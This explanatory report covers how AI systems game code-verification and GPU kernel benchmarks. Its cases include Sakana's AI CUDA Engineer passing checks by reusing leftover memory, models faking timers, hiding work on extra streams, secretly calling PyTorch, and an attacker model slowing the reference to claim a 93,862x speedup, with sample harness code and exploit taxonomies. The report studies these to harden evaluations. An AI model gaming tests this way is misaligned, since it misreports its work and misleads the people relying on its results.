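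Another method alters the program instead of the output and counts how many altered versions the specification rejects. *Spec-Harness* (2026) shows the method's limits with a Java function that swaps the case of a letter. An exact specification scored 0.94, and one that allowed any lowercase letter to become any capital letter scored 0.36. The empty specification should have scored 0 but got 0.09, because the verifier happened to fail on an unrelated check in one altered program. The score can rank specifications, but it doesn't show what to repair.

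All of these tests depend on examples that somebody thought to include, so a model trained on them could learn to fit the examples, as models do with weak test suites. Comparing the whole specification with a trusted one avoids this. *Re:Form* (2025) rewards a specification only if its precondition is no stricter than the reference's and its postcondition is at least as strong. *CLEVER* is stricter and requires a proof that the two specifications are equivalent.

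The trusted specification must also be correct. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used AI agents to audit *CLEVER* and judged the reference specifications wrong in 80 of 161 problems. The *CLEVER* team reviewed and accepted every finding. An earlier check by another team, which tried many generated inputs, had flagged only 18 problems, 16 of them for weak postconditions. Across several runs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote specifications that the agents themselves judged valid for 159 problems, but it proved only 67 equivalent to the reference. Two specifications that no program can satisfy are also equivalent, so an equivalence proof can succeed even when both are useless.

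### Contracts the model cannot change

Several newer projects leave the specification to people. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), the model receives a specification and must return it unchanged. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, which receives contracts only for the functions that outside programs call and writes the contracts for internal functions itself. It took 11.4 hours and $467 to verify a library used by the messaging app Signal. Mechanical checks reject proofs copied from the project's history and edits to protected files.

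Sound outer contracts limit the risk of letting the model write the internal ones. The proof of the outer contract fails if an internal postcondition is too weak to support it, or if an internal precondition is false, because the calling code can't establish it. These safeguards disappear when no proof connects the contracts. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) examines an AI agent's attempt to prove memory safety for a C library that computes SHA-256, a standard digital fingerprint. Rocq accepted all six proof files, but a contract failed to describe what the real library does when an error occurs, and no theorem combined the separate results into a claim about the whole library.

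Fixed contracts can still omit something important. CryptoProver's proofs cover the values that functions return, not how long they take to run. De Moura gives the example of an encryption library whose running time varies with the secret key, which can reveal the key to anyone who measures that time. Such a library could still satisfy a perfect contract about its results. Ruling out the leak requires a separate theorem about timing, which somebody has to think to ask for.

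## The AI CUDA Engineer

Most code optimization relies on tests instead of proofs. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI used such tests to pick the fastest GPU kernels from thousands of attempts, and announced speedups of 10 to 100 times. Within two days, outside programmers showed that some of the results were false. A fault in Sakana's test harness caused some of the false speedups, but others came from badly designed benchmark tasks, which fixing the harness does not correct.

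### How the system searched

ARPU's *Sakana AI Claims 100x Boost in AI Training Efficiency* quotes the company's press release, which describes the goal as "to automate the development of AI using AI". The system, called the AI CUDA Engineer, tried to write faster CUDA code for the 250 KernelBench tasks. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, describe four stages:

1. A language model rewrites the reference program as a plain function that takes all its parameters as inputs.
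2. A model translates the function into CUDA. If the code fails to compile or gives wrong values, another model summarizes the error and the first one tries again.
3. An evolutionary search looks for faster versions. In each of ten generations, several models propose four new GPU kernels, and the harness tests and times them.
4. The system keeps working GPU kernels in an "innovation archive" and shows them to the models as examples for similar tasks.

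Optimizing one operation cost about $15 in model fees and took less than two hours.

In the third stage, each prompt includes up to five earlier GPU kernels that passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest. This helps the models identify which changes saved time, but it also spreads exploits, because kernels that exploit the check tend to be the fastest and the system presents them as the best examples to build on. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) later reported the same effect in agents built by a team at Nvidia. Once one attempt had exploited the check, later attempts tended to inherit the exploit.

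### The claims and the retraction

The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes Sakana's claim of speedups "as high as 10–100x" over PyTorch. The project page by Lange and colleagues reported larger speedups of 381x on instance normalization, which rescales the values in each channel of an image, and 147x on multiplying lower triangular matrices. The median speedup over all 250 tasks was much smaller, at 1.34x.

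Simple arithmetic makes the 147x figure doubtful. A lower triangular matrix has only zeros above its diagonal. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, and if both matrices are lower triangular, only about n³/6 of these don't involve those zeros. A program that skips the others can be about six times as fast, if it uses the hardware equally well. To reach 147x, it would also have to use the hardware about 25 times as well as PyTorch's matrix multiplication, which relies on some of the most carefully tuned code available.

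Sakana published the report on 20 February, and people on X began running the GPU kernels themselves. One of them measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a copy of a TechCrunch article. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a subtle bug in Sakana's code and noted that two of the company's benchmark runs had given conflicting results.

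By 22 February, Sakana had posted a statement thanking a user called @main_horse for discovering that its system had found a way to "cheat" (Scrapbox, *AI CUDA Engineer*). Sakana said that a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" had let the system avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases", and that the system could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). The company apologized and promised a revision. Its chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the real gain would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or between 1.1x and 2x (Techmeme, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*).

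Lange and colleagues write in their revised report that the exploit occurred in "a small percentage of cases", but they don't give the percentage. They list speedups of about 4.1x for instance normalization and at most about 4.5x for the triangular matrices. They don't identify the GPU kernels that used the exploit, but these two are likely candidates because their speedups dropped so much. The project page still advertised 381x and 147x in November 2025.

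Sakana had already encountered a version of this problem. According to Halfacree's original article, written before the apology, the company had discarded some early results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. The exploit still got into the published figures, even though Sakana knew about it and checked the top results by hand.

Kowatek's news article further exaggerated the claim, describing it as a hundredfold speedup in training AI models. The February system handled only the forward pass, which computes a network's output, and not training. The largest reported speedups were also for single operations. On ResNet-18, a complete image-recognition network, the report claims a speedup of 1.44x.

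### The memory-reuse exploit

Requesting memory from a GPU is slow, so PyTorch keeps the blocks that a program releases and reuses them without erasing them first. When a program allocates an output with `torch.empty`, it gets a block that still contains old data. Skipping the erasure saves time and is safe as long as the program then writes to every position.

A simplified harness shows how this can go wrong:

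```
answer = reference(x)      # the right answer, in memory block A
expected = answer.cpu()    # a copy outside the GPU, for the comparison
del answer                 # PyTorch releases block A without erasing it
result = candidate(x)      # asks for an empty output, receives block A
passed = close(result.cpu(), expected)
```

The candidate needs an output of the same size as the answer, so PyTorch allocates block A for it. The candidate writes little or nothing and returns the block. The comparison passes because the block still holds the right answer from the reference program. In the timing run, the harness measures a program that does almost no work.

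A harness can leak the answer even if it never frees the memory holding the final result. Suppose the reference program multiplies two lower triangular matrices and then sets every entry above the diagonal to zero. The product is already lower triangular, so the intermediate result is identical to the final one, and PyTorch frees the intermediate result's memory when the function finishes.

More tests of the same kind would not catch this. The harness computes the right answer for each input and leaves it in memory, so the kernel would still pass with more random inputs or inputs of a new shape. A stricter tolerance would not help either, because the output matches the reference exactly. An exact match is a warning sign, since GPU kernels that do the computation themselves often differ from the reference by small rounding errors.

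One repair is to run the candidate first, before the right answer exists, but this doesn't help if the harness has already run the reference on the same input, for example to time it. Another is to overwrite the released memory before the candidate runs, ideally with NaN ("not a number"), a value that fails every ordinary comparison. This protects only the blocks that the harness overwrites. Running the two programs in separate processes is safer, because PyTorch doesn't pass released blocks from one process to another.

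A model can produce this exploit by accident. A GPU kernel that starts too few threads, or fails without reporting an error, leaves the old contents of memory in place and passes the test. Models may then copy the pattern from their prompts without any understanding of why it works.

The company Wafer describes a related failure on AMD hardware, in which a GPU kernel requested more fast on-chip memory than the chip allows and read whatever data lay past the limit. Wafer now rejects a GPU kernel if its output changes by even one bit between runs. That test alone would miss the memory-reuse exploit whenever the memory block holds the same correct answer in both runs. Wafer also empties PyTorch's store of released blocks between timing runs, so leftover data is less likely to hide a fault.

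### Compromised tasks in KernelBench

The revised February report still claimed speedups of at least 50x for a few operations. A better harness had not removed these because the tasks themselves were flawed. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, had found about 40 problematic KernelBench tasks and published its work on 14 February, six days before Sakana's announcement. Lange and colleagues cite METR's filtering but kept all 250 tasks to make their results comparable with KernelBench's.

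Sakana applied a filter in September. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a newer version of the system, with newer models, on KernelBench's 100 single operations and 100 short combinations of operations. The average speedup was 3.13x over all 200 tasks but only 1.49x after they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated. They excluded a task if it met any of these conditions:

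- All its outputs lie between −0.01 and 0.01, where rounding errors can hide a wrong result.
- The standard deviation of its outputs is below 0.01 across different random inputs and model parameters.
- Its output is nearly uniform along one of its dimensions.
- Changing the random input changes the output by less than 0.01.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the reference program inefficient or found that it did redundant work.

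The list of compromised tasks includes 19 of the single operations and 69 of the combinations. It also covers six of the eight GPU kernels that the February report highlighted for these two groups. One of the six, with a reported speedup of over 100x, applies a convolution, then group normalization, and then averages everything. With its usual settings, group normalization shifts the values so that their average is the same for any input. A program can therefore output that average without computing the convolution.

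If 3.13x is an ordinary mean over all 200 tasks, the excluded tasks averaged about 5.2x. Two GPU kernels, with speedups of 51x and 124x, would explain about half of the drop to 1.49x. A few extreme results can change a mean greatly but hardly affect the median in the February report.

The corrected average isn't neutral either, because about 60 of the 88 exclusions rest only on Claude's judgment that the reference program was inefficient. Some of those tasks may be reasonable, since an optimizer should merge several simple PyTorch steps into one GPU kernel. The four numerical conditions are easier to defend because they identify tasks that a program could pass while largely ignoring its input.

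### Two shortcuts that give the right answer

In their September paper, Lange and colleagues present the GPU kernels with 51x and 124x speedups as examples of "cheating". Both kernels use a valid mathematical shortcut to compute the same result as the reference program.

The GPU kernel with the 51x speedup multiplies a diagonal matrix by a matrix B with N rows and M columns. The reference program builds the full N × N diagonal matrix, which is almost entirely zeros, and multiplies it by B using N²M multiplications. The GPU kernel instead multiplies each row of B by one diagonal entry, which takes NM multiplications. A programmer could make the same reduction in one line of PyTorch, so most of the 51x speedup comes from the inefficiency of the reference program.

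The 124x GPU kernel depends on a property of softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers z₁, …, zₖ into positive shares that add up to 1. The share for zᵢ is

exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)).

The task performs a three-dimensional convolution, averages the result over all channels, adds a constant and applies softmax across the channels. It then applies tanh and multiplies by a scaling factor. But only one channel is left after the averaging, and softmax of a single number is exp(z)/exp(z) = 1. Every output is therefore tanh(1), or about 0.76, times the scaling factor. The GPU kernel writes this value everywhere. Its source code still contains loops for the convolution, but nothing uses their result, so the compiler can delete them and, judging by the speedup, probably did.

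Both GPU kernels allocate uninitialized memory for their output, as the memory-reuse exploit does, but they fill every position. They still return the right answer when run alone in a new process, whereas a GPU kernel that relies on leftover memory returns garbage. The corresponding difference in formal proving is between a valid proof of a badly chosen theorem and a false proof that the checker accepts.

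The difference determines which repair works. Comparing outputs can't catch the shortcut in the softmax task, just as it can't in the three always-zero tasks that Zhang and colleagues dropped from KernelBench. The softmax task has to be removed or changed, for example by applying softmax to more than one channel. The diagonal task needs a better reference program. Removing every badly designed task would not stop the memory exploit, which also works on well-designed tasks.

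The distinction also matters to anyone who uses the code or trains a model on the results. A user whose program multiplies by full diagonal matrices would benefit from the 51x GPU kernel. Rewarding that kernel would teach a model a real, if elementary, optimization, while rewarding memory reuse would teach the model to return wrong results outside the harness. The softmax shortcut is in between, since it is correct but replaces a computation that nobody would want. Hari and colleagues also dropped a task whose output is always zero, though they accept that writing zeros is arguably a valid optimization.

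The code for the diagonal GPU kernel also contains an ordinary bug, unrelated to the 51x speedup. The kernel processes 128 columns at a time, and when the number of columns isn't a multiple of 128, the threads past the edge write zeros when they should write nothing. In a matrix with 100 columns, the zero for the nonexistent 101st column of one row lands in the first column of the next, where it can replace a correct value. The kernel passed KernelBench, which tests each task at only one input size. Testing at several sizes could have caught the bug.

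### Later checks of Sakana's archive

Sakana published 30,615 of the system's GPU kernels, and classed 17,481 of them as correct. Other researchers have since examined parts of this archive.

*Kernel Contracts* (2026), which proposes a language for specifying what GPU kernels must do, attributes Sakana's problems to the lack of tests on input shapes outside the benchmark. Such tests would catch code that works at only one size, including the bug in the diagonal GPU kernel. They would not have prevented the best-known false speedups, because the softmax shortcut is correct for every shape and the memory exploit passes on any shape as long as the harness computes an answer first.

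The most common fault in the archive is code that works only with certain input shapes, according to *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), which tested 213 of the archive's GPU kernels. All of them failed at least one test, but mainly because the tests covered number formats that the kernels were never meant to support. When the precision tests were excluded, 43 kernels (20.2%) still failed. Of these, 37 could not handle other input shapes, nine mishandled numbers extremely close to zero, and four gave results that varied between runs, with some kernels failing in more than one way.

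Only one of the 213 GPU kernels returned wrong values. This is good evidence that the memory exploit was uncommon in the archive, because a kernel that relied on it should fail in a different harness. But a random sample of this size could still miss a problem that affects 1% of the archive, and the false passes would be concentrated among the fastest kernels, which supplied Sakana's headline figures.

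For each of 59 KernelBench problems, Hari and colleagues took the fastest GPU kernel that the archive listed as correct and had a language model review its code. If the model rejected it, they moved on to the next fastest. The archive had no correct GPU kernel for two problems. The model accepted a kernel for 52 of the other problems and accepted none for the remaining five. It reviewed 450 candidates in total and rejected nearly 400, either for exploiting the benchmark or for only calling PyTorch's own operations. The accepted kernels had a geometric mean speedup of 1.13x.

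This estimate relies on Sakana's own timings, since the Nvidia team didn't run the code. A GPU kernel that looks complete but fails silently on the hardware could pass the review and keep its false speedup. Still, 1.13x is close to the lower end of the range Ha gave in February 2025.

### What the system achieved under robust-kbench

The September paper by Lange and colleagues also introduced robust-kbench, a smaller benchmark with stricter tests. A GPU kernel's output must match the reference to within 10⁻⁵ across several input sizes, parameter initializations and random seeds. The tasks come from common neural networks and include backward passes, which compute how to adjust the parameters during training. The harness averages 2,000 timed runs after 25 warm-up runs.

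The newer system generates eight proposals at a time. Three language-model reviewers check each one for compilation errors, memory errors and wrong numerical results, and only the four most promising go to a GPU. This raised the share of valid kernels in forward passes from 55–70% to 80–85%. The reviewers were right 73% to 82% of the time, but each figure comes from 30 examples. The reviewers make the search more efficient, but whether a kernel passes still depends on tests on real hardware.

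The figures below are speedups on Nvidia's H100 processor over ordinary PyTorch and over `torch.compile`, PyTorch's built-in optimizer. A figure less than 1 means the GPU kernel was slower.

| Task | Speedup over ordinary PyTorch | Speedup over `torch.compile` |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 12.52x | 0.18x |
| Llama RMS normalization | 3.93x | 2.39x |
| Convolution, ReLU and pooling | 3.40x | 5.49x |
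| Linear layer with ReLU | 2.65x | 5.58x |
| ResNet block | 2.49x | 2.59x |
| Linear layer | 2.21x | 6.16x |
| Llama feedforward block | 1.00x | 1.02x |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.91x | 24.87x |
| Linear layer with ReLU, backward | 1.20x | 1.87x |
| Linear layer, backward | 1.19x | 1.84x |
| Max pooling, backward | 1.14x | 1.09x |
| Cross-entropy loss, backward | 0.97x | 1.98x |

The speedups depend heavily on the baseline. The GPU kernel for layer normalization is 12.52 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch but more than five times slower than compiled PyTorch. The 24.87x speedup for cross-entropy loss is measured against compiled PyTorch, which is far slower than ordinary PyTorch on that task. A user would choose whichever version of PyTorch is faster. Against that baseline, Sakana's system was faster on eight tasks, by 1.09x to 3.40x, roughly even on one and slower on three.

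These improvements are real, and the system found them for about $5 per task. But Sakana designed both the system and the benchmark, and several tasks come from a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The system achieved essentially no gain on the feedforward block from Llama, a family of large language models.

The speedups also depend on the input shapes and processor used in the search. The GPU kernels for layer normalization and the linear layer with ReLU lost some of their advantage on input shapes that the search had not used, but the kernel for the ResNet block did not. On another Nvidia processor, the RTX 4090, the ResNet block's speedup over ordinary PyTorch fell from 2.49x to 1.34x.

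## GPU kernel benchmarks after the AI CUDA Engineer

KernelBench, on which Sakana had tested its system, also needed fixing. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* introduces a revised version and lists ways models had passed the original without doing the required work. Some called PyTorch or an Nvidia library instead of writing CUDA code, or wrote CUDA code and never ran it. Others returned results left over in memory, as in Sakana's case, or ran computations that the timer didn't measure. The lab patched the exploits it knew about but warned that new ones kept appearing, "often even harder to detect".

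### KernelBench v0.1 and the speed of light

Many of the original tasks were too small to time reliably. Dozens ran for only microseconds on an H100 processor, so the fixed delay of launching a program on the GPU could outweigh the computation. In the revision, the lab enlarged the inputs, aiming for run times of 1 to 15 milliseconds on tasks made of one operation or a short chain of operations. PyTorch's time for ReLU, for example, rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. The lab also rearranged tasks whose steps cancelled out, such as a softmax placed after an average that left only one value, but it missed some. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues found three remaining tasks that always output zero.

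The lab also recommended a check that doesn't require knowing how an exploit works. A GPU has a maximum rate of arithmetic and a maximum rate of moving data, so every task has a minimum running time, which engineers call its speed of light. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, operations. With 16-bit numbers, an H100 can perform at most 990 trillion operations per second, so the multiplication takes at least 0.14 milliseconds. Moving the three matrices to and from memory takes at least 0.03 milliseconds, but this can happen at the same time. The minimum running time is therefore 0.14 milliseconds, and a GPU kernel that appears to finish sooner has skipped something.

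The same arithmetic shows that the 374x ReLU speedup must come from a shortcut. The input's 1.6 billion numbers take up 6.4 gigabytes. The H200 processor that Zhang and colleagues used can read 4.8 terabytes per second, so reading the input alone takes 1.3 milliseconds. Even if PyTorch needed the full 6.97 milliseconds, a 374-fold speedup would cut the running time to 0.019 milliseconds, about one-seventieth of the time needed to read the input.

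This check catches only impossible speeds. A fake that takes twice the minimum time looks like excellent engineering.

### What Kevin-32B learned to copy

Exploits can spread through training as well as through a search like Sakana's. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) describe what they call the first model trained by reinforcement learning to write CUDA kernels. They gave a failed kernel a reward of 0 and a correct one 0.3 plus its speedup over PyTorch. A genuine kernel that ran at half PyTorch's speed therefore earned 0.8, while a program that only called PyTorch earned about 1.3.

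In early experiments, a small model soon copied the PyTorch reference, inherited the reference's code, or wrapped its own attempt in code that fell back on PyTorch if anything went wrong.

The training method amplified these successes. It scored each of 16 answers to the same task by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If eight answers succeed with equal rewards and eight fail, each success scores 1. If one answer copies PyTorch and the other 15 fail, the copy scores √15 (about 3.9), however small its reward was. Training therefore reinforces copying most strongly on tasks the model can't yet solve without it.

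Baronio and colleagues switched to a more capable base model, QwQ-32B, which produced legitimate solutions more often. It still took a shortcut on tasks that chain several operations, writing CUDA code for the simple steps, such as ReLU, and leaving the convolution, the step worth optimizing, to PyTorch. The team then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators. With 16 parallel attempts of eight rounds each, the trained model solved 82% of 100 test tasks, up from 56% for its base model, and its mean speedup rose from 0.53x to 1.10x.

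The ban on library calls is effective, but it also rules out sound engineering. Calling a well-tuned library for a convolution is often the best choice, and the resulting program gives correct answers at its measured speed. The call counts as an exploit here only because the task was to replace the library.

### Six ways to avoid writing a GPU kernel

A year later, models had more elaborate ways of doing the same thing. The company Makora trained OpenAI's GPT-5 to write GPU kernels in Triton, a language that resembles Python. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, list six types of exploit:

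- A *baseline kernel* calls the PyTorch operation that it should replace.
- An *identity kernel* does the same and then passes the result through a custom GPU kernel that only copies it.
- A *no-op kernel* uses custom code to add zeros or multiply by ones.
- With an *unused output*, a custom GPU kernel performs a calculation and the program ignores the result.
- A *ghost optimization* contains a custom GPU kernel in a branch that never runs.
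- A *forgotten kernel* is one that the program defines but never calls.

All six can return correct values on any input because PyTorch does the actual computation. Better test inputs would therefore catch none of them, so Makora had to inspect the code.

Makora's first check starts at the program's entry point and follows every name referenced there. If it never reaches a custom GPU kernel, the reward is zero. This excludes forgotten kernels and plain library calls, but the other four types of exploit all reference a custom kernel in reachable code. For these, Makora used GPT-5 as a judge, with a prompt that described the known exploits and included an extra label for unfamiliar ones. The judge and the model in training had the same origin, so they could easily share blind spots.

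Makora also chose a reward that levels off as speedup increases. A correct GPU kernel as fast as PyTorch's compiler earns 0.55, one three times as fast earns 0.90, and no speedup can earn more than 1. A fake 374x speedup would earn more than 100 times as much as a real 3x speedup under Kevin's formula, but only about a tenth more under Makora's. This greatly reduces the advantage of faking an extreme speedup, though it doesn't stop exploits.

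### Five targets

The exploits found since 2025 attack five different parts of the evaluation, and a defence for one part usually does nothing for the others.

| Target | Example | Value outside the harness | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output values | Return ReLU's input unchanged | Wrong on other inputs | Hidden inputs of a different kind |
| Timer | Run the work in a queue that the timer ignores | Correct, but no faster | Wait for all queues, or forbid extra ones |
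| Precision | Calculate with 16-bit numbers and return 32-bit ones | Faster, but less accurate | Tighter tolerances |
| Caching | Return an answer saved from an earlier run | Useless on new data | New inputs and memory addresses for each run |
| Library | Call the PyTorch operation meant for replacement | Correct, at PyTorch's speed | Inspection of the code |

### How Nvidia rejected 589 submissions

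In March 2026, Nvidia published a count of such exploits in *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026). Teams of AI agents optimized 235 tasks drawn from 124 AI models, and the harness rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total.

The largest group, 259 submissions, calculated in lower precision than the task required. Another 134 replaced the timing functions, so the harness recorded false times. A further 100 used extra streams, which are separate queues of GPU work, and the timer missed that work because it measures only one queue. Another 67 were rejected for returning saved answers, and the remaining 29 for rarer methods. One trick the team observed was to return an object that looked like an output but did no calculation until the harness compared it with the reference, after timing had ended.

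Some of these exploits could be accidents. A CUDA graph records a series of GPU operations so that a program can replay them quickly. In one submission, the custom code used the wrong stream, so it ran during the recording but was not recorded. The first run filled the output with correct values, which stayed there while the timed replays did nothing. A programmer who forgot to pass the stream along would get the same result.

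Nvidia combined two kinds of defence. A language model first reads the source code of every submission, looking for hidden streams, saved answers and unauthorized file access. The harness then runs the program in a separate process and watches what it does:

- It counts the active threads and compares the memory addresses of the timing functions before and after the run, which reveals a replacement.
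- It forces the GPU to finish all outstanding work and accepts only ordinary, fully calculated outputs.
- It tests correctness several times on random inputs.
- It copies the inputs before each timed run and shifts their memory address by 256 bytes, so a program can't use the address to look up a saved answer.

Each of the two methods catches some exploits that the other misses. Code can be written to hide its purpose from a reader, as in some submissions that embedded compiled machine code as text, but it still leaves traces when it runs. Code that saves an answer is easy to recognize by reading, but it may leave no trace that the harness measures. People also review any submission that is about to become a new baseline.

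As a precaution, the harness forbids all extra streams, which also rules out legitimate programs that use them to overlap work. Lin and colleagues accept this because the large computations in language models rarely benefit from several streams.

The 14.5% rejection rate also depends partly on the rules, which allow lower precision if the result still meets a tight tolerance. The choice of tolerance therefore affects whether a submission counts as an optimization or an exploit. Without the precision cases, the rejection rate is about 8%. The submissions weren't independent either, since agents in later rounds could build on accepted work from earlier ones. The rate also leaves out any exploits that went undetected.

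To catch some fake speedups, the benchmark calculates the minimum possible runtime for each task, called the speed of light, and flags any faster result for investigation. The calculation uses the shapes of the inputs but not their values, so the benchmark could also flag a legitimate program that takes advantage of repeated or structured data. A more serious weakness is that most programs run much slower than the limit. Lin and colleagues note that a GPU kernel can be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum runtime. A program can therefore fake a large speedup without being flagged.

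### Hidden input distributions

None of Nvidia's timing checks would catch GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut, which targets the output values. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues tried to catch this kind of exploit by changing the test data. They had seven models each write five GPU kernels for every one of KernelBench's 250 tasks except the three whose output is always zero. A kernel had to be correct on the original input and on the same input multiplied by 3, 0.01, and −1. The models never saw the three scaled inputs.

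Testing on negated inputs exposed the ReLU shortcut. For an input of −0.7, ReLU returns 0, but the shortcut returned −0.7. Its error on the negated inputs reached 1.

Changing the input size would not have caught the exploit, because the code ran a genuine ReLU on any other shape. Zhang and colleagues also kept the shapes fixed because GPU programmers legitimately write code for one size. A compiler can optimize a loop much better when the number of iterations is fixed in advance, for example at 64.

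Normally distributed inputs would have been enough in this case. The Stanford lab's announcement describes them as KernelBench's default, with half the values negative, and lists a mixture of five distributions as an option. Yet the ReLU task that Zhang and colleagues tested draws its inputs uniformly between 0 and 1, so none are negative.

The two changes of scale mainly catch unintentional errors. One of GPT-5.5's GPU kernels calculates a variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. This formula is algebraically correct, but rounding can make its result badly wrong. For example, the variance of 10,000 and 10,001 is 0.25, which the formula gives as 100,010,000.5 minus 100,010,000.25. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, both numbers round to 100,010,000, so the result is 0. The kernel passed on the original inputs, but its error reached 0.236 when the inputs were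 three times as large.

*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes Huawei's benchmark for its Ascend processors, which has 20 public test cases for each of 53 operations and another 80 that stay on the company's server. The cases vary the shapes and values of the inputs, and include infinities, NaN, all-zero inputs and the largest numbers a format can hold. At least half of the public cases have dimensions that don't fit the hardware's preferred block size.

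Hidden cases stop a model from tailoring its code to the public ones. However, the 80 hidden cases follow the same design rules as the 20 public ones, so a flaw that the design rules don't account for, and that no public case can expose, will probably go undetected by the hidden cases too.

### How much of the drop came from exploits

Under the stricter evaluation, GPT-5.5's average speedup across all tasks fell from 1.43x to 0.88x, so its GPU kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. None of the seven models reached 1x. Most of GPT-5.5's drop has a cause other than the removal of exploits.

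The main cause is that KernelBench leaves TF32 off for its reference program. TF32 is a hardware mode that rounds 32-bit inputs to about three significant digits and lets recent Nvidia processors multiply matrices up to eight times faster. PyTorch users can enable it with one line of code, so a model could beat the original reference just by enabling it.

On chains of operations, the fairer baseline reduced GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67x to 0.88x, and the hidden inputs lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85x. The hidden inputs mattered more on single operations, where they reduced the average speedup from 1.37x to 1.17x, and the fairer baseline then reduced it to 0.90x. On a logarithmic scale, the baseline accounts for about 95% of the drop on chains and 62% on single operations.

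The ReLU shortcut accounts for a large share of the rest. These averages are geometric means, so one speedup of 374x among 99 solved tasks multiplies the average by the 99th root of 374, or about 1.06. If a legitimate ReLU kernel would have matched PyTorch's speed, this exploit accounts for more than a third of the drop in average speedup on single operations under the hidden inputs. Some of the remaining drop came from numerical mistakes like the faulty variance, so caught exploits account for even less of the total drop than these figures suggest.

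The treatment of TF32 also shows that researchers have not agreed on what counts as a precision exploit. Lin and colleagues reject some programs for calculating in lower precision, while Zhang and colleagues give the reference program a lower-precision mode. Either rule can be fair if it applies equally to the reference program and the program being tested.

Models do achieve real speedups over a fair baseline. In BF16, a 16-bit format, the baseline is fair from the start because PyTorch uses the fast hardware automatically. GPT-5.5 averaged a 1.63x speedup on the chains in this format, mostly by merging steps so that the GPU moved less data.

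### One model attacks, another repairs

Harness designers had mostly added defences after somebody noticed an exploit. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automate this cycle with three roles:

1. A hacker gets up to three attempts to earn a high score without doing the task. In the main version of the method, it can read the checker's code.
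2. A fixer studies the successful exploit and changes the checker to reject it.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If the new checker rejects its solution, the loop discards the repair.

The loop repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out. Tasks with the same harness also share repairs, so a fix for one can protect the rest.

The team ran the loop on KernelBench's 100 single operations for about a day, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. Access to the code led the hacker to unusual ideas. Speedup is the reference program's running time divided by the submission's, so a submission can raise it by slowing the reference. In one task, the hacker searched the computer's memory for the reference program and made it perform pointless matrix multiplications before each timed run, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862x. A stronger model without access to the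 code never tried this in 49 attempts.

Zhong and colleagues then tested the checker from one task, square matrix multiplication, against two stronger models. Some attacks followed exploits published by other teams, and the models produced others without help. An attack succeeded if it scored at least a 12x speedup. An honest solution passed if the checker accepted it and its speed was at least half of PyTorch's.

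| Checker | Published exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unaided attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unaided attacks, Claude Opus 4.7 | Honest solutions accepted, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Honest solutions accepted, Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 61% | 98% | 90% |
| Final, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final, with two defences relaxed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% | 92% |

The checker in the middle row, produced by the automatic repair loop, blocked every attack because it blocked everything, including honest solutions. To save time, the team had used a fixed reference solution as the solver. This solution never called the standard PyTorch function for compiling custom CUDA code, so it still passed after a repair disabled that function. A fixer noticed and corrected the problem once, but later rounds copied the faulty defence back from other tasks. After the run, the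 team used Gemini 3 Flash to relax the excessive defences, and the honest solutions passed again.

The bottom row shows that the repairs work on exploits from models that took no part in the loop. Zhong and colleagues also present it as evidence that a weaker model can defend against stronger ones. But the stronger models wrote their attacks only once, and the team scored the same programs against every version of the checker, so those models had no chance to adapt to the final version. The loop's own hacker, which did adapt, was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds, so the checker was almost certainly still open to attack, despite the zeros. The 12x threshold also leaves out fakes with a more believable speedup.

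Access to the code and shared repairs made a large difference. Without either, the hacker gave up after two rounds, and the resulting checker stopped none of the Opus attacks that had worked on the original checker.

The loop was less successful on Terminal Bench, a collection of varied command-line tasks, where a language model served as the solver. Over 77 tasks, the success rate of unaided attacks fell from 39% to 17%, and that of attacks based on published ideas fell from 50% to 39%. The share of honest solutions accepted also fell, from 76% to 65%. When the solver makes only one attempt, its success shows only that one honest approach still works. In one task about fixing a statistical program, a new test rejected solutions that reached the goal by changing the formula.

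### Speed inside a serving system

Another approach is to measure GPU kernels inside the software that uses them rather than in isolation. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has 31 tasks taken from changes that developers made to PyTorch and to vLLM and SGLang, two systems that run language models for users. An AI agent writes the Triton code, and the harness installs it in the system the task came from.

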